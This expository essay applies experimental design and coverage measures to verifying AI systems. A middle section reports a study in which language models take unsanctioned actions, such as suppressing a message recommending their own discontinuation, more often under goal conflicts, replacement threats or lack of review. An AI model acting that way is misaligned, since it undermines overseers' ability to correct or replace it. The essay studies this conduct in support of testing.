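How should a statistician divide $N$ observations among the possible inputs? Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, compared two aims. One is to make the determinant of $M$ as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible parameter values as small as possible in volume. The other is to minimise the variance of the worst prediction over all inputs. They proved that the same designs achieve both, and that the worst variance is then exactly $k\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma$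 is the standard deviation of the noise. (A design here is a set of proportions, so with a whole number of probes the result holds up to rounding.)

The proof has two steps. First, the leverages of the probes average $k/N$, so the largest leverage can't be below $k/N$. Second, if some input had a leverage above $k/N$, moving a little of the testing effort onto it would increase the determinant, so a design with the largest determinant has no such input.

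In the three-feature example, the lowest possible worst-case variance is $3/1000$, which the even split attains. Kiefer and Wolfowitz also note that whenever a best design uses exactly $k$ distinct inputs, it gives each the same share. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes how to check a design with the theorem by computing the variance across all possible inputs. If the variance never exceeds the theorem's value, no other design does better. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) applies the theorem to preference learning, in which a model learns from people's preferences between responses.

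The expression $k\sigma^2/N$ does not depend on the number of possible inputs. By Kiefer and Wolfowitz's argument, some best design needs at most $k(k+1)/2 + 1$ distinct inputs. With three features that is seven, however many prompts users can send. A developer who can't run every prompt might therefore still be able to cover every direction. The number of probes needed grows in proportion to $k$. Keeping the standard error to 0.055 on every input takes 1,000 probes with three features and about 333,000 with a thousand.

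Thin testing also makes a developer more vulnerable to systematic errors in the results, such as an automated grader misjudging one kind of answer. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study agents that learn a policy from a fixed dataset after an adversary has altered a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it. The adversary does the most damage by concentrating on the direction with the least data. In the lopsided design, altering one result in a thousand is enough to make the estimate for the third feature useless. Collecting more data doesn't help if the altered fraction stays the same. With $k$ features, some direction always has at most $1/k$ of the data, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once $k$ reaches $1/\varepsilon$. If 1 percent of results are altered, that is a hundred features. Real graders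 aren't adversaries, but they probably err most on unusual answers, which may well be the ones that the tests sample least.

### Testing only the directions that matter

Kiefer and Wolfowitz's design guards against every possible input. A developer verifying one property over a stated set of inputs can ignore any direction that no deployment input uses. The developer can also ignore a direction if changing the rule along it would not affect the property.

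Suppose every deployment input is $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The second feature is then irrelevant. Using 429 of the 1,000 probes on the first feature and 571 on the third gives a standard error of 0.044, which is lower than with the even split. If the developer can submit the deployment input itself, repeating it 1,000 times reduces the standard error to 0.032. Those repetitions determine only the combination $0.6\,\theta_1 + 0.8\,\theta_3$, which is all this property requires.

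Suppose that half of the deployment inputs are $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and half are $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$, and that the property concerns the average response. The third feature cancels out of the average, which depends only on $(0.6, 0, 0)$. Even with the lopsided tests, the standard error of the predicted average is only 0.02, while the response to each single input remains uncertain by 0.80. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly measures coverage by the average feature vector. That measure suits a claim about average performance but would be far too lenient for a claim that no user will get a dangerous answer.

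For claims about individual inputs, a stricter measure compares the energy that deployment puts into each direction with the energy that the tests put there, and takes the worst ratio. Zhang and colleagues call it the relative condition number:

$$\kappa = \max_v \frac{v^\top\Sigma_{\text{dep}}\,v}{v^\top\Sigma_{\text{test}}\,v}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{test}} = M/N$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the tests, and $\Sigma_{\text{dep}}$ is the same average over deployment inputs. A low $\kappa$ means good coverage. It is 1 when tests and deployment have the same distribution, and infinite when deployment uses a direction that the tests didn't cover. Directions that appear in neither don't affect $\kappa$, because Zhang and colleagues set $0/0$ to zero. Their stronger condition, uniform coverage, requires the tests to have positive energy in every direction, whether or not deployment uses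 it, and is close to persistent excitation.

The ratio $\kappa$ gives an error bound because the average leverage of the deployment inputs is at most $\kappa k/N$. If all deployment inputs are $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, $\kappa$ is 640 for the lopsided tests and 3 for the even split. When the features only record an input's category, $\kappa$ is the largest ratio of a category's frequency in deployment to its frequency in the tests. For example, if a user always leaves OpenAI's Nerdy setting on and one test probe in forty uses it, $\kappa$ is 40.

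How much excitation the developer needs also depends on how close the model comes to breaking the property. To verify that a response stays below some limit $\ell$ for every input in a set, the developer needs

$$\hat\theta^\top\phi + \mu\sqrt{\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi} \;\le\; \ell$$

for every feature vector $\phi$ in that set. This is a noisy counterpart of the definition of informative data that van Waarde and colleagues use, because every rule that remains plausible has to have the property. Let the limit be 1, and suppose that the lopsided tests predict a response of −2 to $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. With the classical factor of 2.8, the upper end of the interval is $-2 + 2.24 = 0.24$, so the property holds for this input in spite of the single probe on the third feature. If the prediction were 0, the upper end would be 2.24 and the developer could claim nothing. The even split would put it at 0.15.

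### Choosing from a list of candidates

Sometimes a tester can list every rule that the system might follow. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, analyse a linear system $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t$ with Gaussian noise, when the true pair $(A, B)$ is one of $N+1$ known candidates. They require an input to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert(A-A_i)x_t + (B-B_i)u_t\big\rVert^2 \ge c > 0$$

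for every false candidate $i$, with distances measured relative to the noise. In other words, over a block of $\tau$ steps each false candidate must make predictions that differ from the true ones by some minimum amount on average. This is weaker than persistent excitation, because the input only has to stir the directions in which the candidates disagree.

The lone probe on the third feature can be enough in this setting. If the tester knows the first two parameters and knows that the third is either 0 or 5, they can take one reading with noise of size 1 and pick whichever value is nearer the reading. This choice is wrong only 0.6 percent of the time. If all the candidates agree about the third feature, the tester doesn't need the probe.

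The evidence that Chatzikiriakos and colleagues' method needs grows slowly with the number of false candidates, $N$. It grows with $\log(N/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error. At 95 percent confidence, going from a hundred false candidates to a million raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 16.8, so the tester needs about 2.2 times as much evidence, provided that the extra candidates are no harder to tell from the truth.

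The "low gain" in the title is the gain from active design, which means choosing inputs based on earlier results. In one example, the system has one input, and two candidates differ only in a single entry of $A$, which is 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other. Random inputs are already optimal in this case. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues then add $d$ more inputs and states about which the candidates agree. A random input now puts only $1/(d+1)$ of its power into the channel that distinguishes the candidates, so a well-designed input gives $d+1$ times as much information for the same power.

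In their simulations with four candidate systems that differed in a few entries, designed inputs identified the true system far faster than random ones. With 20 alternatives generated at random around the true system, the advantage was much smaller. Designing inputs seems to help most when the tester already knows roughly where the uncertainty lies, and random inputs are hard to improve on when it could be anywhere.

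The guarantees require the true system to be on the list, and Chatzikiriakos and colleagues leave the case where it is missing to future work. A customer who wants to know which of three published models a provider is serving may have a complete list, but the developer of a new model does not.

### What the bound takes for granted

The error bound is a theorem, so it applies to a trained model only if the model satisfies the theorem's five premises. Extending the bound to deployment requires a sixth premise, about the inputs that users will send.

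1. The response is linear in the features, though not necessarily in the input. If the premise fails, the error bars can be tiny and wrong. Suppose the true response is $x^2$, and a tester fits a straight line to a million probes spread evenly between 0 and 1. The fitted line is close to $x - 1/6$. At $x = 3$ it predicts 2.8 with a standard error of 0.009 (for noise of size 1), and the true response is 9. Yes-or-no responses cause a milder problem. If the log-odds of a "yes" are linear in the features, *An Experimental Design Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (2022) notes that the best worst-case value may be far above Kiefer and Wolfowitz's $k$. A probe carries information in proportion to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of a "yes", so estimating the log-odds of an answer that comes up once in a thousand takes about 250 times as many probes as for one that comes up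 half the time.

2. The tester knows the features. $M$ covers only the features on the tester's list. If a model also responds to the apparent mood of the user, and the list leaves mood out, every leverage can be low although no probe ever varied the mood. A hidden trigger is an extreme case.

3. The tester can reach every direction. Mania and colleagues assume that, from any state, some short series of inputs leads to a feature vector with at least a fixed component along any direction the tester chooses. An agent's response to having real money in a real bank account may be out of reach in a test.

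4. The directions are few enough to test. With feature vectors of length at most one, the least-tested direction gets at most $1/k$ of the energy per probe, however well the tester plans, as *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) points out. With infinitely many directions that share has no positive minimum. *Data-Driven Control in Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (2026) shows that the classical excitation condition is then still necessary but no longer guarantees informative data.

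5. The system stays the same. $M$ adds up old and new probes as if they all concerned one rule. Frozen weights help, but a new system prompt, a new tool or a growing memory can change the response while the developer goes on counting the old probes.

6. Deployment inputs lie within the tested directions, so that $\kappa$ is finite and preferably small. Users choose most of these inputs, and an agent's own actions help to determine the rest.

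Leverage is high when directions are out of reach or too numerous, or when a deployment input points in a new direction, so it gives a tester some warning of these problems. It can stay low when the response is nonlinear, the list of features is incomplete, or the system has changed since the tests. In those cases, a developer can report a small error bound in good faith however large the actual error is.

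## Choosing probes that reach every direction

A tester who wants to add energy in a neglected direction needs a probe whose feature vector points that way. In a dynamical system, the tester often can't choose one directly, because the features depend on both the state and the input, and the tester sets only the input. For example, a parent who wants to know what happens when a swing rises so high that its ropes go slack must first get it that high by pushing in time with its motion, because pushes at random moments mostly cancel out.

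### A region that random inputs almost never reach

Mania and colleagues construct a system in which this difference decides whether the tester learns anything at all about part of the rule. The state and the input each have $d$ coordinates, the state starts at zero, and no input may be longer than 1. There is no noise. The rule switches when the state gets far enough from zero:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 x_t + u_t & \text{if } \lVert x_t\rVert \le \tfrac32,\\[2pt] A_2 x_t + u_t & \text{if } \lVert x_t\rVert > \tfrac32, \end{cases}$$

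where $A_2$ is some $d \times d$ matrix. This is still linear in the unknown numbers, because the feature map can list the state twice, once for each region, and set the copy for the other region to zero.

If the tester repeats one input of length 1, the state's length goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, so it crosses the boundary at the third step. Suppose instead that each input has length 1 and a random direction. With $d = 1$, every input is 1 or −1, and the first three agree a quarter of the time, which takes the state across the boundary. With $d = 100$, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so successive inputs hardly reinforce one another. The squared length of the state then averages about 1.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. The boundary is at a squared length of 2.25, nearly eight standard deviations above that average. The probability of crossing it shrinks exponentially as $d$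 grows.

Until the state crosses, the features for the outer region have no energy, and every matrix $A_2$ fits the data.

### Planning a route to the least-tested direction

Mania and colleagues propose that the tester repeat four steps.

1. Find the least excited direction. The tester computes the information matrix $M$ from all the data so far and takes the unit eigenvector $v$ with the smallest eigenvalue.

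2. Plan a route. Using the current estimate $\hat A$ and ignoring noise, the tester looks for a series of at most $H$ inputs that ends at a feature vector with a large component along $v$. A route that ends at a feature vector with leverage above some threshold $\beta$ is also acceptable.

3. Follow the route with feedback. Noise and errors in $\hat A$ push the system off course, so the tester checks the actual state before each input, and picks the input that should bring the next state closest to the planned one. If some available input would have leverage above $\beta$, the tester uses it at once and abandons the rest of the route.

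4. Re-estimate $\hat A$ by least squares from all the data, and go back to the first step.

Each route yields at least one useful probe, even though the tester plans with an estimate that is least reliable in the directions they want to reach. The error of a prediction is at most $\mu$ times the square root of the leverage. If leverage is low along the whole route, as judged by the threshold $\beta$, the predictions are good and the tester arrives close to where they meant to go. If the route passes through a point with high leverage, the predictions there may be poor, but the high leverage also makes a probe at that point informative.

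The tester can't be diverted in this way forever. Adding a probe $\phi$ changes the determinant of the information matrix according to

$$\det(M + \phi\phi^\top) = \det(M)\,\big(1 + \phi^\top M^{-1}\phi\big),$$

so every probe with leverage of at least $\beta/2$ (which allows for missing the planned point slightly) multiplies the determinant by at least $1+\beta/2$. But $T$ probes of limited length can raise the determinant only to about the $k$-th power of $T$. The number of diversions therefore grows no faster than a power of $\log T$, and nearly all later routes lead to the direction that the tester was aiming for.

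### The price of each factor

After $T$ steps, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the theorem gives

$$\lVert\hat A - A\rVert \;\le\; C\,\frac{b}{\alpha}\,\sqrt{\frac{d + k\log(B^2T) + \log\frac{\pi^2T}{6\delta}}{T/H - N_e}}.$$

The left side is the largest possible prediction error for a feature vector of length one. As before, $b$ bounds the noise, $B$ bounds the length of a feature vector, $k$ is the number of features, and $d$ is the number of outputs.

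Here $\alpha$ measures controllability in feature space. It is a length, unlike the $\alpha$ in the definition of persistent excitation, which is an energy. By assumption, the tester can reach a component of at least $\alpha$ in any direction, from any state, within $H$ inputs. If the tester can reach the hardest direction only half as strongly, $\alpha$ halves and the error bound doubles. Restoring the original bound then takes about four times as many steps.

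The planning horizon $H$ appears because the tester can count on only one useful probe per route, so $T$ steps guarantee only $T/H$ useful probes. A longer horizon usually allows a larger $\alpha$, just as more pushes send a swing higher, but it reduces the number of guaranteed probes.

$N_e$, the limit on the number of diversions, depends on $T$ only through logarithms but grows roughly as the square of $k$. If the unspecified constant in $\beta$ equals 1, the limit is about 6,000 routes for three features, two outputs, feature vectors of length at most one, 95 percent confidence and a million steps. This is a worst case, and a real search would probably waste far fewer.

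The formula looks too optimistic for large $k$, because the least-covered direction gets at most $1/k$ of the total energy. A lemma in the same 2020 paper divides by $k$, but the final result omits this division. Restoring it multiplies the error bound by about $\sqrt k$.

### What the tester must already have

The feature map must be both known and smooth enough that a small change in the state never causes a large change in the features. The switching system fails this condition because its features jump at the boundary. Mania and colleagues also describe a smoothed system that satisfies it, in which one rule gradually gives way to the other. They assume as well that the tester can see the whole state and that the true system belongs to the assumed class.

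The noise must satisfy

$$b \le \frac{\alpha}{c\,L\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{H-1})},$$

where $c$ is a constant greater than 2, $L$ limits how fast the features change with the state, and $\gamma$ limits how much a deviation from the route can grow in one step, even with the best correction. For a pendulum $\gamma$ is slightly above 1, because a push changes the speed at the next step but the position only at the step after that. With $\gamma = 1.1$ and $H = 50$, the sum in the bracket is about 1,160, so the noise would have to be more than two thousand times smaller than $\alpha/L$. Mania and colleagues call this condition pessimistic for the pendulum, which a good controller can keep on course.

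Finding a route is computationally intractable in general. The theorem assumes an oracle that always finds one, on the grounds that planners often succeed in practice.

The hardest assumption to accept is that, before the first route, the tester already has a record with energy of at least 1 in every direction, and more if the noise is large. In a system with two regions, that record has to include visits to both. The theorem therefore covers a tester who has already seen a little of every kind of behaviour and wants to measure it precisely, but not one who hasn't yet discovered the outer region.

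Mania and colleagues leave open what to do when some directions can't be reached from any state. They remark that the tester would then not need the missing parameters to predict or control the system. That is right if users can't reach those directions either.

### When random inputs are enough

Many systems can be identified without planning the inputs. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, note that independent random inputs suffice for linear systems, where least squares can then converge at the best possible rate. They extend this to nonlinear systems whose features are real-analytic, meaning that around every point a convergent power series gives the function's values. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are real-analytic, as are the equations of a pendulum or a quadrotor.

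To see why this helps, take any unit vector $v$. The component of the feature vector along $v$, $v^\top\phi$, is a weighted sum of analytic functions, so it is analytic too. An analytic function that is zero throughout some region, however small, is zero everywhere. But $v^\top\phi$ is zero everywhere only if one feature is a linear combination of the others, and the tester can remove such redundant features in advance. Its zeros then fill no volume, so noise with a continuous spread has a positive chance of landing outside them. One random step from any state therefore gives some energy in every direction. This argument doesn't apply to the switching system, because its outer-region features are zero throughout the inner region but not everywhere.

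Musavi and colleagues prove that, for a stable system with bounded noise, there are positive numbers $s$ and $p$ such that the component along any direction $v$ is at least $s$ in size with probability at least $p$, whatever happened before. This is a probabilistic version of persistent excitation. The error then falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, as it does for linear systems.

However, the error bound is also proportional to $1/(ps)$, and nobody has a general formula for $p$ and $s$. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems*, leave finding one to future work. Their examples of analytic functions include GELU, an activation function in many language models, so the theorem can cover a network in which only the last layer's weights are unknown. ReLU, an older activation function, is exactly zero for every negative number and doesn't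 qualify. But at −8, GELU is only about $-5\times10^{-15}$. With noise of size 1, a tester whose probes all stayed near that point would need about $4\times10^{28}$ of them to estimate the corresponding weight with a standard error of 1. Analyticity guarantees a signal, but the signal may be far too weak to measure, so a steep but smooth threshold is hardly easier to test than a true switch.

Smoothness without analyticity isn't enough even in principle. The 2026 paper gives the example

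$$x_{t+1} = a\,f(x_t - 4) + b\,u_t + w_t, \qquad f(z) = \begin{cases} e^{-1/z^2} & z > 0,\\ 0 & z \le 0,\end{cases}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are unknown parameters that both equal 1. The function $f$ has derivatives of every order, but it is not analytic at zero. With inputs between −2 and 2 and noise between −1 and 1, the state never exceeds 3, so $f$ stays at zero and $a$ stays unknown. Planning wouldn't help here, since even a constant input of 2 can't take the state past 3. The tester would have to push harder than the limit allows. In a version with $n$ coordinates and unbounded Gaussian inputs, the state can reach the informative region, but the probability shrinks exponentially in $n$.

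The positive result also applies to a system in normal operation under an analytic policy that keeps it stable, if the tester adds some continuous random noise to each input. That would ease the old conflict between running a plant well and learning about it, at least where $p$ and $s$ are not too small.

Musavi and colleagues compare the approaches on a simulated pendulum, counting the samples needed to estimate two parameters to a precision of $10^{-4}$. The figures are averages over five runs:

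| Inputs and estimator | Samples | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, least squares | 160,000 | 12 seconds |
| Planned inputs (the method of Mania and colleagues) | 41,000 | 20 seconds |
| Random inputs, set membership | 3,500 | 187 seconds |

Planning cut the number of samples to about a quarter, though the runs varied a lot. Set-membership estimation keeps every set of parameters consistent with the noise staying within its known limits at every step. With purely random inputs, it needed about a twelfth as many samples as the planned experiment. The comparison is a little uneven because the methods had different stopping rules and set membership requires a known hard limit on the noise. Still, where random inputs already reach every direction, a tester may gain more from a better estimator than from better inputs.

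### How much planned inputs save

Random inputs can be adequate but use more samples than necessary. Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2020), in *Active Learning for Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, study E-optimal design, which makes the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ as large as possible, whereas Kiefer and Wolfowitz's designs maximise the determinant. The best input depends on the unknown matrix $A$, so their method works in rounds. The tester starts with random inputs and estimates $A$. In each later round, the tester computes the periodic input that would be best if the latest estimate were right, applies it for three times as long as the previous round, and estimates $A$ again. Half of the input power goes into random noise throughout. Wagenmaker and Jamieson prove that, up to a constant factor, no other method needs fewer samples when the required confidence is very high.

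In one of their examples, the system keeps a fraction $1 - 1/d$ of every coordinate at each step. A steady push of size $g$ along one coordinate builds up to $dg$, with energy $d^2g^2$. Independent random pushes of the same typical size partly cancel, so their energy reaches only about $dg^2/2$. Random inputs therefore need on the order of $d$ times as many samples, even if the tester tunes the noise strength in each direction optimally. With 100 coordinates that is a large increase, but far smaller than the exponential increase in the switching system. The benefit of planning also depends on the problem, and Chatzikiriakos and colleagues found linear examples in which there is none.

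The steady push works because it keeps the same direction for many steps, and a random input that varies slowly can do the same. Arbelaiz, Arora and Pillow (2026), in *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems*, simulate a system with two resting points and a barrier between them. Under weak inputs, the state can stay near one resting point for a long time and keep supplying nearly the same data. In their receding-horizon method, the tester plans several inputs ahead at each step, applies only the first, updates the model and plans again. The tester scores each plan by how much it should reduce the uncertainty of predictions over a chosen region, which is more relevant to verification than the uncertainty of the parameters.

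Each method got 250 readings, and the random inputs had the same power as the planned ones. Planning 10 or 15 steps ahead generally worked better than planning two steps ahead, and left fewer runs stuck with high uncertainty. The planned inputs clearly beat white noise, which changes independently at every step. Pink noise was the strongest competitor, because its slow fluctuations push in one direction long enough to carry the state over the barrier. A tester who can't plan might get much of the benefit from random inputs that persist for a while, if they can guess roughly how long the pushes need to last.

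In other systems the measured gains are small. Xie and Bemporad (2025), in *Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification*, train small neural networks to predict the water level in the lower of two connected tanks from the voltage of a pump. Their method picks voltages where the model recently made large errors nearby or has few earlier samples. It raised the share of variance explained from 97.92 to 98.17 percent for one type of network and from 96.67 to 97.24 percent for another. For the first type, choosing the voltage that led farthest from all earlier samples did equally well. Another method, which trains several models and picks the input on which they disagree most, did worse than random inputs.

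These scores probably understate the benefit of planning, because Xie and Bemporad tested every model on data from random voltages. The test data therefore resemble the random training data, and errors in states that random voltages seldom produce barely affect the average score. When they required the planned experiments to keep the water level within limits, the planned data did no better than random data collected without those limits, and usually did worse. A developer who avoids harmful situations during testing faces a similar disadvantage.

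### Learned dynamics in soft robots

Soft robots are a harder case because nobody can write down a short list of features for a body that bends everywhere. In *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration*, Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) use an ensemble of neural networks to predict how such a robot will move. They use an estimate of the ensemble's uncertainty in place of leverage, and a planner looks for actions that lead to the states where that uncertainty is greatest.

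One of Zheng and colleagues' robots is a simulated flexible arm with 58 state variables and 12 control signals. When the torques are random and independent at each step, they tend to cancel, and the arm relaxes before it moves far. Large bends require a coordinated series of torques, which independent draws almost never produce. The researchers tested the models on 17,451 transitions from movements towards 500 targets spread evenly over the arm's reach. The mean squared error was about 4.6 times as high with random torques as with planned exploration. Even with five times as much data, random exploration performed much worse than the planned method on the harder of two reaching tasks.

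A third model was trained on data from the arm practising a single reaching task. Its error was 14 times that of the model trained on planned exploration and about three times that of the model trained on random torques. The practice had concentrated the data along one path. A developer who tests an agent mainly on the tasks it was built for may have the same problem.

Zheng and colleagues then put a rigid ball in the arm's way. The ball has no effect until the arm touches it, so contact works like a switch. A model trained in an empty workspace predicted that the arm would pass straight through the ball, while a model trained with the ball present reproduced the bend. So a neural network can learn a switch if the data include it, but exploring an empty workspace, however thoroughly, can't provide data about contact with a ball.

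### Steering a language-model agent

For an agent built on a language model, the tester's inputs are messages, files and tool results. The state is everything in the agent's context plus whatever its tools have changed in the outside world. The controllability assumption would then mean that, for any feature direction and from any point in any conversation, some series of at most $H$ inputs leads to a situation with a component of at least $\alpha$ along that direction.

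This is easier than testing a robot arm in one respect, because the tester can start a new conversation at any time. They can often write the earlier turns themselves, so the model can start forty turns into an argument. They can also save a history and try several continuations from the same point, so errors in following a plan don't have to build up. Mania and colleagues instead assume one continuous run in which the tester can't return to an earlier state.

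A written history can't always replace a real one, though. Suppose an agent behaves differently after it has deleted a customer's files and found no backup. The tester can describe that event in text, or build a copy of the customer's system and wait for the agent to make the mistake. The description may leave out something the agent would have noticed, and the mistake may never happen in the copy. Other situations depend on months of accumulated memory. Users will eventually put the agent in some of these situations, so the tester can't dismiss them as unreachable.

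Most ordinary test suites consist of short, unrelated prompts. If a language model has regions it reaches only under sustained pressure, such prompts are like the independent torques, and the conversation stays close to where it started. A user who presses the same point for fifty turns is more like the repeated input in the switching system. Whether a given model has such regions is an empirical question that a tester can't answer with single-turn prompts.

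The guarantee for random inputs doesn't carry over to prompts, even if every function in the network is analytic, because the proof needs inputs spread over a continuous range. In an example from Musavi and colleagues, a feature is $\sin u$ and the tester draws $u$ only from $-\pi$ and $\pi$, so the feature is always zero. Tokens form a finite set, so a finite sample of prompts could miss a direction in the same way. A tester with white-box access could feed the network continuous vectors in place of tokens, and random vectors would excite some directions that no text can. But users can only send text, so results about those directions wouldn't apply to deployment.

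Planned probing has different problems. Adding the word "not" can reverse a reply, so a small change in the text may cause a large change in the features. Randomness in the model's output can also have a large effect, since one different word early in an answer can change the rest of the conversation. The planner would have to search an enormous set of possible messages, using a model of the agent that is already good enough to predict where each message leads. The tester can still search by trial and error and may find a great deal, but the theorem no longer guarantees that every direction will get its share of probes.

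The tester would also need to know which directions to probe. Without a feature map for the language model, they can't compute the information matrix, so they can't take the first step of the algorithm.

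## What counts as a feature direction in a neural network

A tester can use physics to list a swing's features in advance, but has to choose the features for a neural network. They can come from the test scenario, the network's internal activity or its parameters. Each choice gives a different information matrix, so how thorough a test suite looks can depend on which one the tester uses.

### Factors of the scenario

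The simplest feature map is a list of things the tester can change about a scenario. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) uses one to study what leads language models to take unsanctioned actions, which are those the humans in charge would disapprove of. The work was done at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In one of the 11 test environments, the model picks out important chat messages for a chief executive, and one message recommends discontinuing the model. The unsanctioned action is to suppress that message.

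The team varied 12 factors. Six of them are strategic, in that they affect whether an unsanctioned action would serve the model's goals. Examples are whether the model's assigned goal conflicts with the company's, whether someone plans to replace the model, and whether a human will review what it does. The other six include instructions about acting independently, the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and the name of the tag in which the model writes its reasoning. The researchers then fitted

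$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the unsanctioned action, $b$ is a baseline for each model and environment, and $c_i(F_i)$ is the contribution of factor $i$. This is the familiar linear model, with the log-odds as the response and one feature for each value of each factor. The factors have between two and eight values each, which makes about 7.4 million combinations. For one model in one environment, the equation describes them all with 42 independent numbers.

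In each run, the researchers drew each factor's value at random and independently of the others. If threats of replacement had appeared only alongside goal conflicts, no amount of data could have separated the two effects, just as nobody could separate friction from push when the parent always pushed in proportion to the speed. To see more unsanctioned behaviour, the researchers included goal conflicts in 75 percent of runs, but each of three instructions to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions in only 5 percent.

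Their first versions of the environments typically produced none of the behaviour, and a run with a nearly certain outcome provides little information about the log-odds. So they edited the environments until the behaviour appeared. This is risky, because an edit that happens to produce the behaviour when a threat is present may not do so without the threat, and the difference would look like an effect of the threat. To reduce that risk, they tested their edits on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

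Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. They report effects as changes in the odds, where doubling the odds takes a rate from 1 to 2 percent, or from 33 to 50 percent. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, from goal conflicts, and from instructions about misaligned actions or independence. When a goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect on one model in one environment, the effect went in the expected direction 92 percent of the time. Whether the unsanctioned action would work made little difference, and the tag name hardly mattered. Strategic factors accounted for slightly over half of what the 12 factors together explained.

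These results describe changes in behaviour much better than its overall rate. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the unsanctioned action in 89 percent of its runs in one environment and in none of 1,448 runs in another. The baseline $b$ varies widely between environments, and earlier runs do not measure it for a new one. Each untested environment is therefore an unexcited direction in the information matrix. A developer could learn from this study that goal conflicts tend to make misbehaviour more frequent, but not how often a model will misbehave where a customer uses it.

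### When the factors don't simply add up

In the equation, each factor has the same effect whatever the values of the others. When the researchers pooled environments, they also assumed that each factor has the same effect in all of them, which looks doubtful. For the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflict had an especially large effect in one environment, where the user asks for an email opposing a purchase of AI chips. Many models asked for clarification instead of sending the email, which may have been well meant. When the researchers left out this environment and three others with similar ambiguities, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models.

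Järviniemi and colleagues also checked how much their equation missed. For a few pairs of model and environment, they ran each combination of settings 30 times to estimate how well any function of the settings could predict the outcome. With extra factors specific to each environment, the equation explained on average about half of what was explainable, and often much less with only the standard 12 factors. One poor fit probably came from a random seed that determined which transcripts the model had to review. The seed had a large effect on behaviour but was not included among the factors.

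Suppose a model misbehaves only if it faces a threat and nobody is watching, so the response is 1 for that combination and 0 for the other three. With equal numbers of runs in all four, an additive model fitted by least squares wrongly predicts 0.75 for the dangerous combination, 0.25 when only one condition holds, and −0.25 when neither does. More runs make the error bars smaller but don't change these predictions.

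Adding a feature for the combination fixes this, but the number of unknowns grows quickly. Allowing for every pair of values from the 12 factors adds 734 unknowns to the original 42, and allowing for every combination raises the total to 7.4 million. Järviniemi and colleagues tested a few interactions, found nothing significant, and expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects. That expectation seems reasonable for average behaviour, but it is less reliable for a rare failure that needs several conditions at once.

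Developers of self-driving cars manage this with coverage-driven verification. They list dimensions such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers, and divide the possibilities into buckets. Each bucket is a single value or a combination of two. A generator produces scenarios for each bucket and randomises everything else. The engineers count the runs and failures in each bucket, where the number of runs is the energy along that bucket's feature. They then generate more scenarios for buckets with few runs, and add a dimension when a failure points to one they left out.

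A verification engineer whose company sells tools for this method has proposed using it to train and test aligned models, with buckets such as "tempted by profit while running a company". The engineer acknowledges that the argument is by analogy and that failure rates mean little against an adversary who deliberately seeks the worst case. Revising the list is still a practice worth copying, since a fixed list can't reveal what it leaves out. Unlisted features can appear in the randomised part of each scenario, but only if the generator can produce them, and one built around weather and road types will never produce a trigger word in a prompt.

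### Neurons

A tester with white-box access can see what the tests activate inside the network. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds some threshold for at least one test input. They modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests execute. Code coverage is of little use for neural networks, because in most of the systems they tried, a single random input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10 percent of the neurons.

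DeepXplore searches for inputs that activate new neurons and also make several similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One network for self-driving cars steered correctly when shown a picture of a road, but steered into the guardrail when shown a slightly darker copy.

To explain why ordinary tests miss such errors, Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. A clown activates both its "nose" neuron and its "red" neuron, and the network calls the clown a car. Neuron coverage wouldn't reveal this gap in the tests, because an ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red one, so those two pictures cover both neurons without triggering the error. Testing the neurons separately would be enough if the network's output were linear in them, but the output is nonlinear, so these tests can miss an error that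 occurs when both are active.

Later evidence has weakened the case for neuron coverage. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the accompanying adversarial search. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, separated the effect of coverage from that of the search. They attacked eight networks with small changes to input images and added an adjustable pressure to activate more neurons, producing 2,095 test suites. Of 64 correlations between neuron coverage and attack success, 2 were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. As they raised the pressure from zero to its maximum, the average attack success rate fell from 65 to 35 percent.

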